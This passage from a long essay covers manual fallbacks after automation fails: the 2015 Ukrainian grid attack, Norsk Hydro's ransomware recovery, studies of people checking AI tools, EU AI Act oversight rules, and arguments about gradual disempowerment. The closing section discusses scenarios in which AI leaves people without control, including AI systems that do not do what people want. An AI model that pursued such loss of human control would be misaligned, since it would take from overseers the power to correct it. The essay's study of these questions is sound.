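A regional power company's substations lower the voltage of electricity from high-voltage lines to supply homes and businesses. Circuit breakers at each substation connect and disconnect the lines. Operators in a control centre can usually open and close the breakers remotely, and a crew at the substation can also do so if the equipment has hand controls.

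The official American account is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as working for the Russian state, broke into the three companies' networks and opened breakers remotely, all within 30 minutes of each other, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The American investigators interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not examine the technical evidence themselves.

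Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe operators watching cursors move across their screens as the attackers shut down substations. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in. The attackers also wiped computers, disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded one company's phone lines with calls so that customers could not report power cuts. E-ISAC and SANS, in their industry study *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), conclude that the destruction was meant to prevent an automated recovery.

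The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. In the E&E News article *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, Behr and Sobczak (2016) reported that crews drove out, found the open breakers and restored power within six hours. One of the companies initially reported that 30 substations had been disconnected for three hours. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the blackout was short and affected a small share of the country's consumers.

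Restoring the control systems took much longer. According to CISA, all three companies were still running under restrictions two months after the attack. The hardest-hit companies could not trust their own networks, so they spent months in what Sobczak and Behr call "manual mode". Their staff had to do two different jobs by hand, first an emergency repair lasting a few hours and then months of ordinary work in degraded mode.

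CISA advised other companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. An autopilot that disconnects leaves the pilot in charge, but in Ukraine the control system kept running under the attackers' command. Closing a breaker would have achieved little if the attackers could open it again. E-ISAC and SANS therefore recommended that companies rehearse cutting off remote access quickly and switching to manual operation only.

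### Why the crews succeeded

The control room operators could see that something was wrong, but they could act only through the system that the attackers controlled. Their failure was not due to boredom, rusty skills or slow reactions, so better training would hardly have helped. This is another example of Norman's common-mode error. The crews avoided it because they could travel by truck and operate switches by hand, without logging in to the system.

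The crews were not completely independent of the control rooms and phones, which the attackers had interfered with, because they still needed to know which substations were out. But they could find out by driving to a substation and seeing whether its breakers were open.

The crews also had time, because a disconnected line generally stays as it is while somebody drives to the substation, and a crew that is unsure can stop and ask. That afternoon was unusually mild, and hospitals in the region kept backup generators, but the blackout would have become more dangerous if it had lasted for days in freezing weather.

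How well practised the crews were is less certain. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited people who "knew where to go", but they could have known that without having done the job often. However, power cuts were common in these areas, and Ukraine had rationed electricity for much of the decade after independence, so the crews had probably switched substations by hand many times for ordinary reasons.

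The copilots of Air France 447 had almost none of these advantages.

| | Ukrainian repair crews | Air France 447 copilots |
|---|---|---|
| Time before disaster | Hours, probably days | Less than five minutes |
| Recent practice | Probably frequent, because power cuts were common | No training in flying by hand at high altitude |
| Information | They could inspect the breakers | Their airspeed readings disagreed |
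| Controls | Switches that the attackers could not reach | Working controls, but without protection against a stall |
| Cost of pausing to think | A longer blackout | Further loss of control |

Ukraine is therefore strong evidence for keeping people who can restore a system by hand after it fails, but it provides little evidence about people who must take over immediately. The Ukrainian operators had an afternoon to restore the power, so their success does not show that it is safe to rely on a driver who has ten seconds to take the wheel.

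### Recovery on a more automated grid

Some American officials and engineers concluded that their own grid might recover more slowly from a similar attack, because utilities had replaced more of the old equipment and the people who worked it. Michael Assante, one of the investigators behind the E-ISAC and SANS study, had argued before the attack for simpler controls on the most important equipment. In a 2015 paper, he, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman pointed out that hundreds of digital devices supported each major piece of grid equipment. E&E News quotes one of the three remembering a man called Fred, who used to sleep at a substation and change settings when told to. The three suggested that utilities might need to hire people like Fred again, or install controls that nobody can reach from outside.

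Tom Fanning, then head of the large American utility Southern Company, said the industry could be run manually because "we used to do it". That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bainbridge worried that the people who used to do it would retire and that their successors would never have learned.

Manual control is also harder to maintain across several states than in one small region, according to Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including the drive, ten crews could restore 30 substations in three hours, about the time given in the first Ukrainian report. If the attackers had opened breakers at 300 substations, the same crews would have needed 30 hours, even with a hand control on every breaker.

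The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from one attack. Nobody can rerun that attack on a grid without hand controls to see how much longer the blackout would have lasted. In a 2016 review of nine utilities, American regulators found that all had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, but also recommended improvements at length. Written plans don't show how quickly crews could carry them out while attackers were using the control system against them.

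Automation also shortens many ordinary blackouts, since an operator can close a breaker remotely in seconds instead of sending a truck. Eric Spiegel, who ran Siemens's American business, argued that a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts, though he admitted that it gives attackers more ways in. Siemens sells grid equipment, but his argument is sound. A utility that gave up remote control because of what happened in Ukraine would make its customers wait longer for power after storms. Keeping manual controls alongside the automation avoids that delay, provided somebody maintains them.

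### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

Congress took up the idea of a manual fallback within months. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch sponsored the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, whose 2016 version proposed $11.5 million for national laboratories to test analogue and other non-digital controls. It became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill (Senator Jim Risch, *Risch, King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Becomes Law*, 2019).

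Senator Angus King's *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks* (2019) said that the Department of Energy would examine whether to replace some automated systems with "low-tech redundancies", including procedures run by human operators. An attacker would then have to touch the equipment to interfere with it. The press release was only half right in claiming that the 2015 attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology to operate its grid, because manual technology was the backup. The companies normally worked their breakers remotely, which allowed the attackers to open so many of them, and E-ISAC and SANS thought this automation made the companies attractive targets.

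The law required a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories, a working group and a national engineering strategy, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*. By June 2022 the resulting task force had described 20 new categories of security weakness in industrial control systems. It had also produced model system designs and an interactive guide to standards, as Industrial Cyber's *DOE highlights work carried out by SEI ETF* reported. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, added three entries based on this work.

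The strategy, also published in June 2022, promotes "cyber-informed engineering". As the U.S. Department of Energy describes it, engineers consider the worst an attacker could do to a design, then add engineering controls that limit the damage. For example, a mechanical relief valve can keep a tank from bursting regardless of the software's commands. This is closer to the automatic safe states that Bainbridge recommended than to Fred and his dog. It is a sensible use of the money, because a physical limit needs no practice and works at once. But a relief valve cannot restore power afterwards, and the results the department highlighted included no measurement of how quickly American crews could restore it by hand.

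### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to run much of its business by hand after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the company shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers to contain the attack. Its 35,000 employees then worked manually for three weeks to a month, and full recovery took more than a year. Norsk Hydro refused to pay and restored its data from backups.

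Norsk Hydro could still use some of its old ways of working. According to Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, a feature published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, staff searched paper files for customers' orders, and some plants switched to manual procedures. Retired employees who knew the paper system volunteered to come back. Managers could not use the network to send warnings about it, so they wrote signs by hand, photographed them and sent the pictures by phone to plants, where staff had copies made at local print shops.

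Output varied widely between divisions. Energy and bauxite production ran normally, as did primary aluminium production, though with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes for customers, was producing at about half its normal capacity two days after the attack, Norsk Hydro reported. After a week, three of its four units had reached 70–80%, while the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). One likely reason extrusion was hit harder is that a smelter can keep making the same metal, whereas workers at an extrusion plant need to know what each customer ordered, even if they can run the press by hand.

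The first week cost an estimated 300 to 350 million kroner, mostly in lost sales and margins at Extruded Solutions. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* gives the total as about 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time. Idaho National Laboratory and Briggs give a lower figure of about $71 million. These figures cover the whole attack, so they don't show how much working by hand cost. If Extruded Solutions ran at about half its normal output in the first week, and its loss was proportional to the output it missed, stopping completely would have cost the division about twice as much. The division accounted for more than half of the first week's loss, so by this rough estimate, keeping it running saved between 150 and 350 million kroner that week.

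Manual work was only part of the reason Norsk Hydro could sustain production. The company also kept its office computer network separate from its factories, and *Ransomware taught key lessons*, from Norway's industrial safety authority, Havtil, says that this helped. Some machines presumably kept running under their usual automatic controls while people did the work of the office systems. As in Ukraine, the part of the business that did not depend on the compromised network could continue.

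Both recoveries relied partly on old equipment or former staff that happened to be available. Nobody had installed the Soviet switches as a defence against hackers, and Norsk Hydro's pensioners came back as volunteers. In another fifteen years, a company that has replaced its switchgear may have neither the manual switches nor the people who can work without automation, even if nobody decided to give them up.

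### The cost and risk of hand controls

Some security experts would rather spend money on keeping attackers out than on manual controls. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward", and recommended better patches and more secure software. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents American utilities, replied in effect that no defence works every time, so utilities also have to plan for a failure. Neither gave figures for what manual controls cost or how often people make mistakes with them.

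The cost depends heavily on the kind of fallback. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. Thirty substations would need 150 people. At $100,000 each, an invented but realistic figure for an American utility, they would cost $15 million a year, or about $67 a year for each of 225,000 customers. Few customers would want to pay that for protection against a rare attack.

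The Ukrainian companies needed crews who could reach a substation within a few hours, not permanent staff at every one. Utilities already employ such crews to repair storm damage, so the extra cost is mostly for maintaining the hand controls, storing spare parts and practising. That is far less than the cost of permanent staff, but whether it is worthwhile still depends on the value of what the fallback protects.

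A more serious objection is that people operating breakers by hand can make mistakes. Someone who closes the wrong breaker can damage equipment or electrocute a colleague working on the line. The collisions in Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai happened while staff were restoring a service by hand, and a power company under pressure to restore supply could make the same kind of error. Substations have some protection, because relays normally reopen a breaker if they detect a dangerous fault on the line.

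Attackers can try to remove that protection. In December 2016, another attack in Ukraine cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption for just over an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, so that operators would damage the substation when they switched it back on. That attempt failed. After a similar attack, crews may have to check the relays before closing any breakers, even if this prolongs the blackout.

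## People checking the decisions of AI tools

The Ukrainian repair crews could drive to a substation and see whether a breaker was open. An official who checks an AI tool's decision about a patient, a benefit claimant or a defendant may have just as much time, but often has no such direct way to tell whether the decision is right. If a tool rates a defendant as likely to reoffend and the judge imposes a long prison sentence, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. The official is still a live backup and has to notice a mistake before the decision takes effect.

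### Four difficulties and three options

In 2019 Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, at the University of Otago, applied Bainbridge's argument to machine-learning tools that help people make decisions. They divided what they called the "control problem" into four difficulties. The first is capacity, because a tool may process more information, and faster, than its human checker can follow. The second is attention, which fades when a person watches something that rarely goes wrong. The third is attitude, because people come to trust a reliable tool so much that they stop looking for its mistakes. The fourth is currency, because skills fade without practice.

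Zerilli and colleagues concentrated on attitude. They argued that people become complacent about tools that are usually right but still make mistakes that matter. A poor tool keeps its users alert, and a nearly perfect one makes so few mistakes that it hardly matters whether anyone is looking. They therefore saw three options for high-stakes decisions:

- use a tool so fallible that nobody will trust it too much
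- split the decision up and automate only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly
- wait until the tool is reliably better than a human

They thought the second was the most promising, with people doing the parts that suit them and leaving the machine's parts alone.

Under the first option, a mediocre tool can still be useful if it draws on information people lack, such as patterns in thousands of old parole cases. Zerilli and colleagues worried that people would grow complacent as such a tool improved. The laboratory evidence for this option is also mixed, since software with constant but lower reliability did not make people more watchful in the 1992 flight simulation.

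They doubted that training or a second checker would help much. They were more hopeful about catch trials, in which an organisation inserts mistakes to see whether its checkers notice.

### A tool that cannot refuse a claim

Their example of splitting up a decision came from New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public insurer that covers everyone in the country for accidental injury. It received about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. In 2018 it was preparing to let software approve simple claims.

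The software first checks that the claim form is complete, then looks for words that match a known type of accident. A statistical model based on 12 million earlier claims estimates the probability that the claim should be accepted. If the probability is high enough, the software accepts the claim. Otherwise, a second model rates the claim's complexity, and the software accepts the claim if it is straightforward. All remaining claims go to a member of staff, because the software cannot reject claims.

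This restriction limits the harm from a mistake, just as a false alarm does little damage when a metro supervisor can only order a safe stop. If the software wrongly accepts a claim, the insurer loses some money, but no injured person loses cover because of a machine's decision.

The arrangement should also help staff stay attentive. If they handled every claim, they would refuse about one in 25. Suppose the software accepted nine in ten claims, including none that staff would have refused. The remaining 200,000 claims would include all 80,000 that staff would refuse, or two in five, so staff would have a real decision to make most of the time.

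Under this design, people whose claims go to staff wait longer, and staff may start to treat a referral as a sign that something is wrong with the claim. New employees also lose the easy cases they might have learned on. The design works best when one kind of mistake is much less serious than the other, as it is here. It would work less well in a court that let software release defendants but never detain them, because a wrong release might get somebody killed.

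### Better than which humans?

Zerilli and colleagues set the threshold for the third option in two ways. Sometimes they asked for near perfection, as in a car's automatic gearbox, and sometimes for considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert makes. These standards can be far apart. One tool they described as arguably approaching the threshold predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, so it was better than the experts but still wrong in a quarter of cases.

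Complacency can do harm even when a tool makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it. In an invented example, a tool gets 50 of every 1,000 benefit claims wrong, while a caseworker deciding alone would get 100 wrong. An attentive caseworker who reviews the tool's decisions corrects 25 mistakes but changes 10 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 35 wrong. A complacent caseworker who approves everything leaves 50 wrong, so complacency adds 15 wrong decisions per 1,000. It would do no harm only if an attentive caseworker spoiled at least as many decisions as they corrected, which is the same break-even point as for any live backup.

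Somebody also has to measure how good the tool is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of discovering these error rates by checking individual alerts.

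The result of a test depends on which cases it includes. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on law and automation, gives the example of algorithms that set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Most of the studies behind them used groups in which more than 95% of patients had white European ancestry, and the algorithms give black patients too low a dose. A tool like this could do better than doctors on average but worse for a minority of patients.

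A tool can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Sánchez describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm overlooked many Black patients who needed help. When researchers simulated a version that measured illness directly, the share of chosen patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

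Even a good test goes out of date as patients, laws and habits change. Repeating it may be difficult, because after a few years with the tool there may be hardly anyone left who makes the decision without it.

### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

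| Experiments | Result of combining, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

In one set of experiments, software was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the software's advice, so they would have scored higher by always agreeing with it. For every 1,000 reviews, they must have overruled it at least 40 times when it was right. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. For every 1,000 birds, they must have corrected at least 170 of the software's 270 mistakes.

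Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. If so, human checking works worst when a tool outperforms the staff, and those are the tools organisations have most reason to adopt.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

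In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This fits Zerilli and colleagues' preference for splitting decisions up, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. People checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

Medical trials have had similarly mixed results. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women rather than 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do. In a smaller trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

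Sánchez's explanation is that some advice is easier to check, though neither trial tested this. A radiologist can quickly look again at a marked spot on a scan, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. The Swedish trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

Advice can also make people miss things they would otherwise have seen. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a working tool should have, so the real effect could be different. In another study, ten readers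 saw scans containing cancers that an AI had missed. They caught 71% of these cancers without the AI's prompts but only 39% with them.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying skill decay because doctors already record how often they find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

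The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients examined after the change were somewhat younger, though adjusting for age and sex made little difference. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 in a period of about the same length after it, so the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The study had no record of how long they spent looking, an omission that Zhou (2025) criticised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

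The fall was 15.1 points among the five women doctors and 2.9 among the 14 men, so a few people may account for much of it. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

If AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. More likely, they had become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less carefully on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues also suspected that the doctors had become less focused. That would be complacency, and doctors could probably recover from it faster than from a lost skill.

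The result also makes it harder to judge whether AI is better than a human. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, so the software seems to help only when compared with the later unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that some earlier trials might have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. Zhou replied that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

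*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that tested the question more directly. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
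|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly from before AI use to after it, in a comparison that adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. This is reassuring, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may have had little reason to depend on it. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. That switching may have made it harder for them to resume a full search.

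The evidence on learning with AI is more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors trained with AI later had better results than those trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues said it was meant to generate hypotheses, which seems a fair description. One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), proposed scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. Such practice resembles the weekly manual driving that Washington's metro introduced in 1988. The audits are worth having even if the Polish result is a fluke, because without them a hospital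 cannot know what would happen if the software failed.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments often respond to worries about AI tools by requiring a person to approve the tools' decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some stress that officials may overrule the tool, and others require the human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that people cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of checking makes faulty tools seem acceptable. Agencies and vendors can blame the person who approved the decision, much as prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not the company.

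One of Green's examples is Eric Loomis, who was convicted in Wisconsin in 2013 of two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge cited risk scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis objected that the tool's formula was a trade secret, so nobody could check how it had produced the scores. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges could use the scores as one factor among several if they were free to disagree and received a written warning about the tool's possible shortcomings.

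A warning that a score may be wrong doesn't tell a judge how wrong it is for a particular defendant. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that judges cannot give a score the right weight without knowing the reasons for it, and that supervision cannot make up for a tool that is unfit for the job. The ILANZ Conference's *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), slides from a talk to lawyers in New Zealand, also warns that a public body whose staff rely unthinkingly on an algorithm could be illegally giving up its own judgement.

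Green proposes moving the main check from individual officials to institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that any planned human oversight would work. It would then have to open that justification to public review, and could adopt the tool only after democratic approval.

Green's plan would still let an agency use human checkers if it had evidence that they catch mistakes, so governments could improve oversight instead of relying on it less. The agency would have to supply that evidence, which seems right given how often people in the experiments failed to improve on a good tool.

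Another reply is that unaided officials make mistakes too, so a slow approval process could leave people with worse decisions. *Supervising Automated Decisions* cites a 1943 study of 162 college students in which an equation with two variables predicted grades slightly better than counsellors who had interviewed the students and seen many more test results. People with AI also outperformed people alone in both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. The agency's justification should therefore compare the tool with the officials who make the decision now, not with a perfect decision-maker.

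The weakest part of Green's plan is that approving a tool in advance cannot help a person whose circumstances the tool has missed. That person needs to be able to appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. Appeals avoid some of the problems of routine checking, because the official sees fewer cases and the claimant points out what may be wrong. They would work well alongside Green's review, although they help only people who know they can appeal and are able to.

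Policymakers have not generally followed Green's advice. In May, Spatola (2026) wrote in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools used in hiring, public benefits and criminal justice. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is going wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority.

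Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Awareness probably offers little protection. In one trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training about AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them deliberately wrong advice. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

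For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it. Norman's warning about people who rely on one another applies here too, so the check will be more useful if neither person knows what the other decided.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. Organisations could measure the share their own overseers catch by planting mistakes among real cases, a method called catch trials. About 100 planted mistakes would be enough to estimate the share to within ten percentage points. If one case in 50 contained a planted mistake, that would take about 5,000 cases, which a large benefits office might handle in a few weeks. The office would have to correct each planted mistake before it affected a claimant.

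The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, it is 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the first delay mainly to the technical standards not being ready.

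## Whether the ability to take a task back is worth some loss of performance

Article 14 is about overseers who catch an AI tool's mistakes one at a time. An institution may also want to stop using a tool altogether because it has become unreliable, too expensive or unacceptable to the public. It can do so only if it has kept a way to do the task without the tool. Defenders of reserve capacity think this ability is worth some sacrifice even when the machine does the task better than people and nothing has gone wrong yet. They draw on economics, political philosophy and recent writing about society's dependence on AI.

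### Option value

The economic argument began with land use. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in separate work that year, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out a cost of irreversible decisions, which is losing the chance to act on what is learned later.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could turn into farmland. In a simplified version with invented figures, clearing the forest now is worth 200. Preserving it for ever has an equal chance of being worth 320, perhaps because its plants contain valuable genetic information, or only 60. The average is 190, so comparing only these two choices favours clearing it. But the owner could also wait to learn what the forest is worth and keep it if the value is 320. If the value is only 60, the owner could clear it then,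 for a total of 140. Waiting is worth 230 on average, which is 30 more than clearing now. That 30 is the quasi-option value, which the owner loses by clearing the forest now.

Handing a task to a machine is like clearing the forest if the people, equipment and records then disappear. *AI Debris* (2026) calls the judgement and expertise that an organisation loses this way "capability debris", and warns that removing the AI system does not bring them back. But while the forest's owner has to do without the farm while waiting, an organisation can use the machine now and keep the option of going back, as the post office does with its sorting frames. The organisation pays for the reserve but still gets most of the benefit of automation.

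Keeping an option open is useful only if somebody will later know more than they do now. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes this point and adds that reversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that irreversibility is poorly defined, because any loss is in a sense irreversible. For delegation, a more practical question is how much time and other resources it would take to get the task back.

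Either choice can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where acting early commits money that cannot be recovered and waiting allows irreversible warming. Similarly, a hospital that holds back a better diagnostic tool to protect its doctors' skills may lose patients the tool would have saved. The chapter found few estimates of the size of quasi-option value in practice. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forests' value. Option value is therefore a good reason to include reversibility in the calculation, but it may be small.

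### Self-government

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery, even if they signed it willingly. Mill wanted society to respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, which this choice would end. By analogy, voters may let software decide benefit claims, but they should not be able to permanently give up their power to decide how the state treats claimants. The analogy is loose, because an agency that cannot leave its software supplier loses far less than a slave does. But it explains why somebody might value the ability to withdraw even if withdrawing would never improve the results.

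Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit make a related argument about dependence. They hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. A public agency is in a milder version of this position if it would have to accept its supplier doubling the price or changing the model. The worry applies even if the software itself has no aims, because the power belongs to the supplier.

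Legal authority may not be enough to escape this dependence. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, points out that a state can have full jurisdiction over a service and still have no practical way to change its cloud provider. It might have to rewrite applications, move large amounts of data, replace the systems that check users' identities and retrain its staff, all without interrupting the service. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a distinction by Bales that applies here. AI systems could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, or incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want.

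The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. One example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space. This wastes less room than ordinary shelving, but workers cannot find anything without the software. If public decisions came to work the same way, citizens might get good results from a process that none of them could follow.

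Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. The systems can find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and they may treat people more fairly than biased officials do. He sees a conflict between these benefits and citizens' understanding, and doubts that human review alone can resolve it.

Reserve capacity solves only part of this problem. An agency that could return to manual decisions next year may still make decisions today that claimants cannot understand. But if the claimants win the political argument, the agency will be able to do what they ask.

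### Accumulated dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that thousands of decisions to automate tasks could leave people with little influence over society, even though each decision may be sensible by itself. They think that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, every government might be in that position. People could still vote, but the state would have less reason to care what they wanted.

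Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop developing skills they expect machines to take over. This can begin before the machines can do the job, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that if delegation weakens people's abilities enough, they can no longer challenge the machines' decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible.

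*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so temporary delegation does not count. Reserve capacity is one way to keep delegation temporary.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, doubts much of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on AI systems that do not do what people want or leave a few people in power, rather than no one. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would own capital, and governments could tax AI's earnings. Davidson adds that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that reliably serve human interests and make better choices than people. People would also have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it.

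Defenders of the scenario reply that property and tax revenue would protect people only while the state chose to protect them, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although the King has no say in how the government spends them. Critics answer that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, not through a slow decline that nobody noticed.

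Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the protests, political movements and changes of attitude that have redirected earlier technologies. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough for the usual corrections to work.

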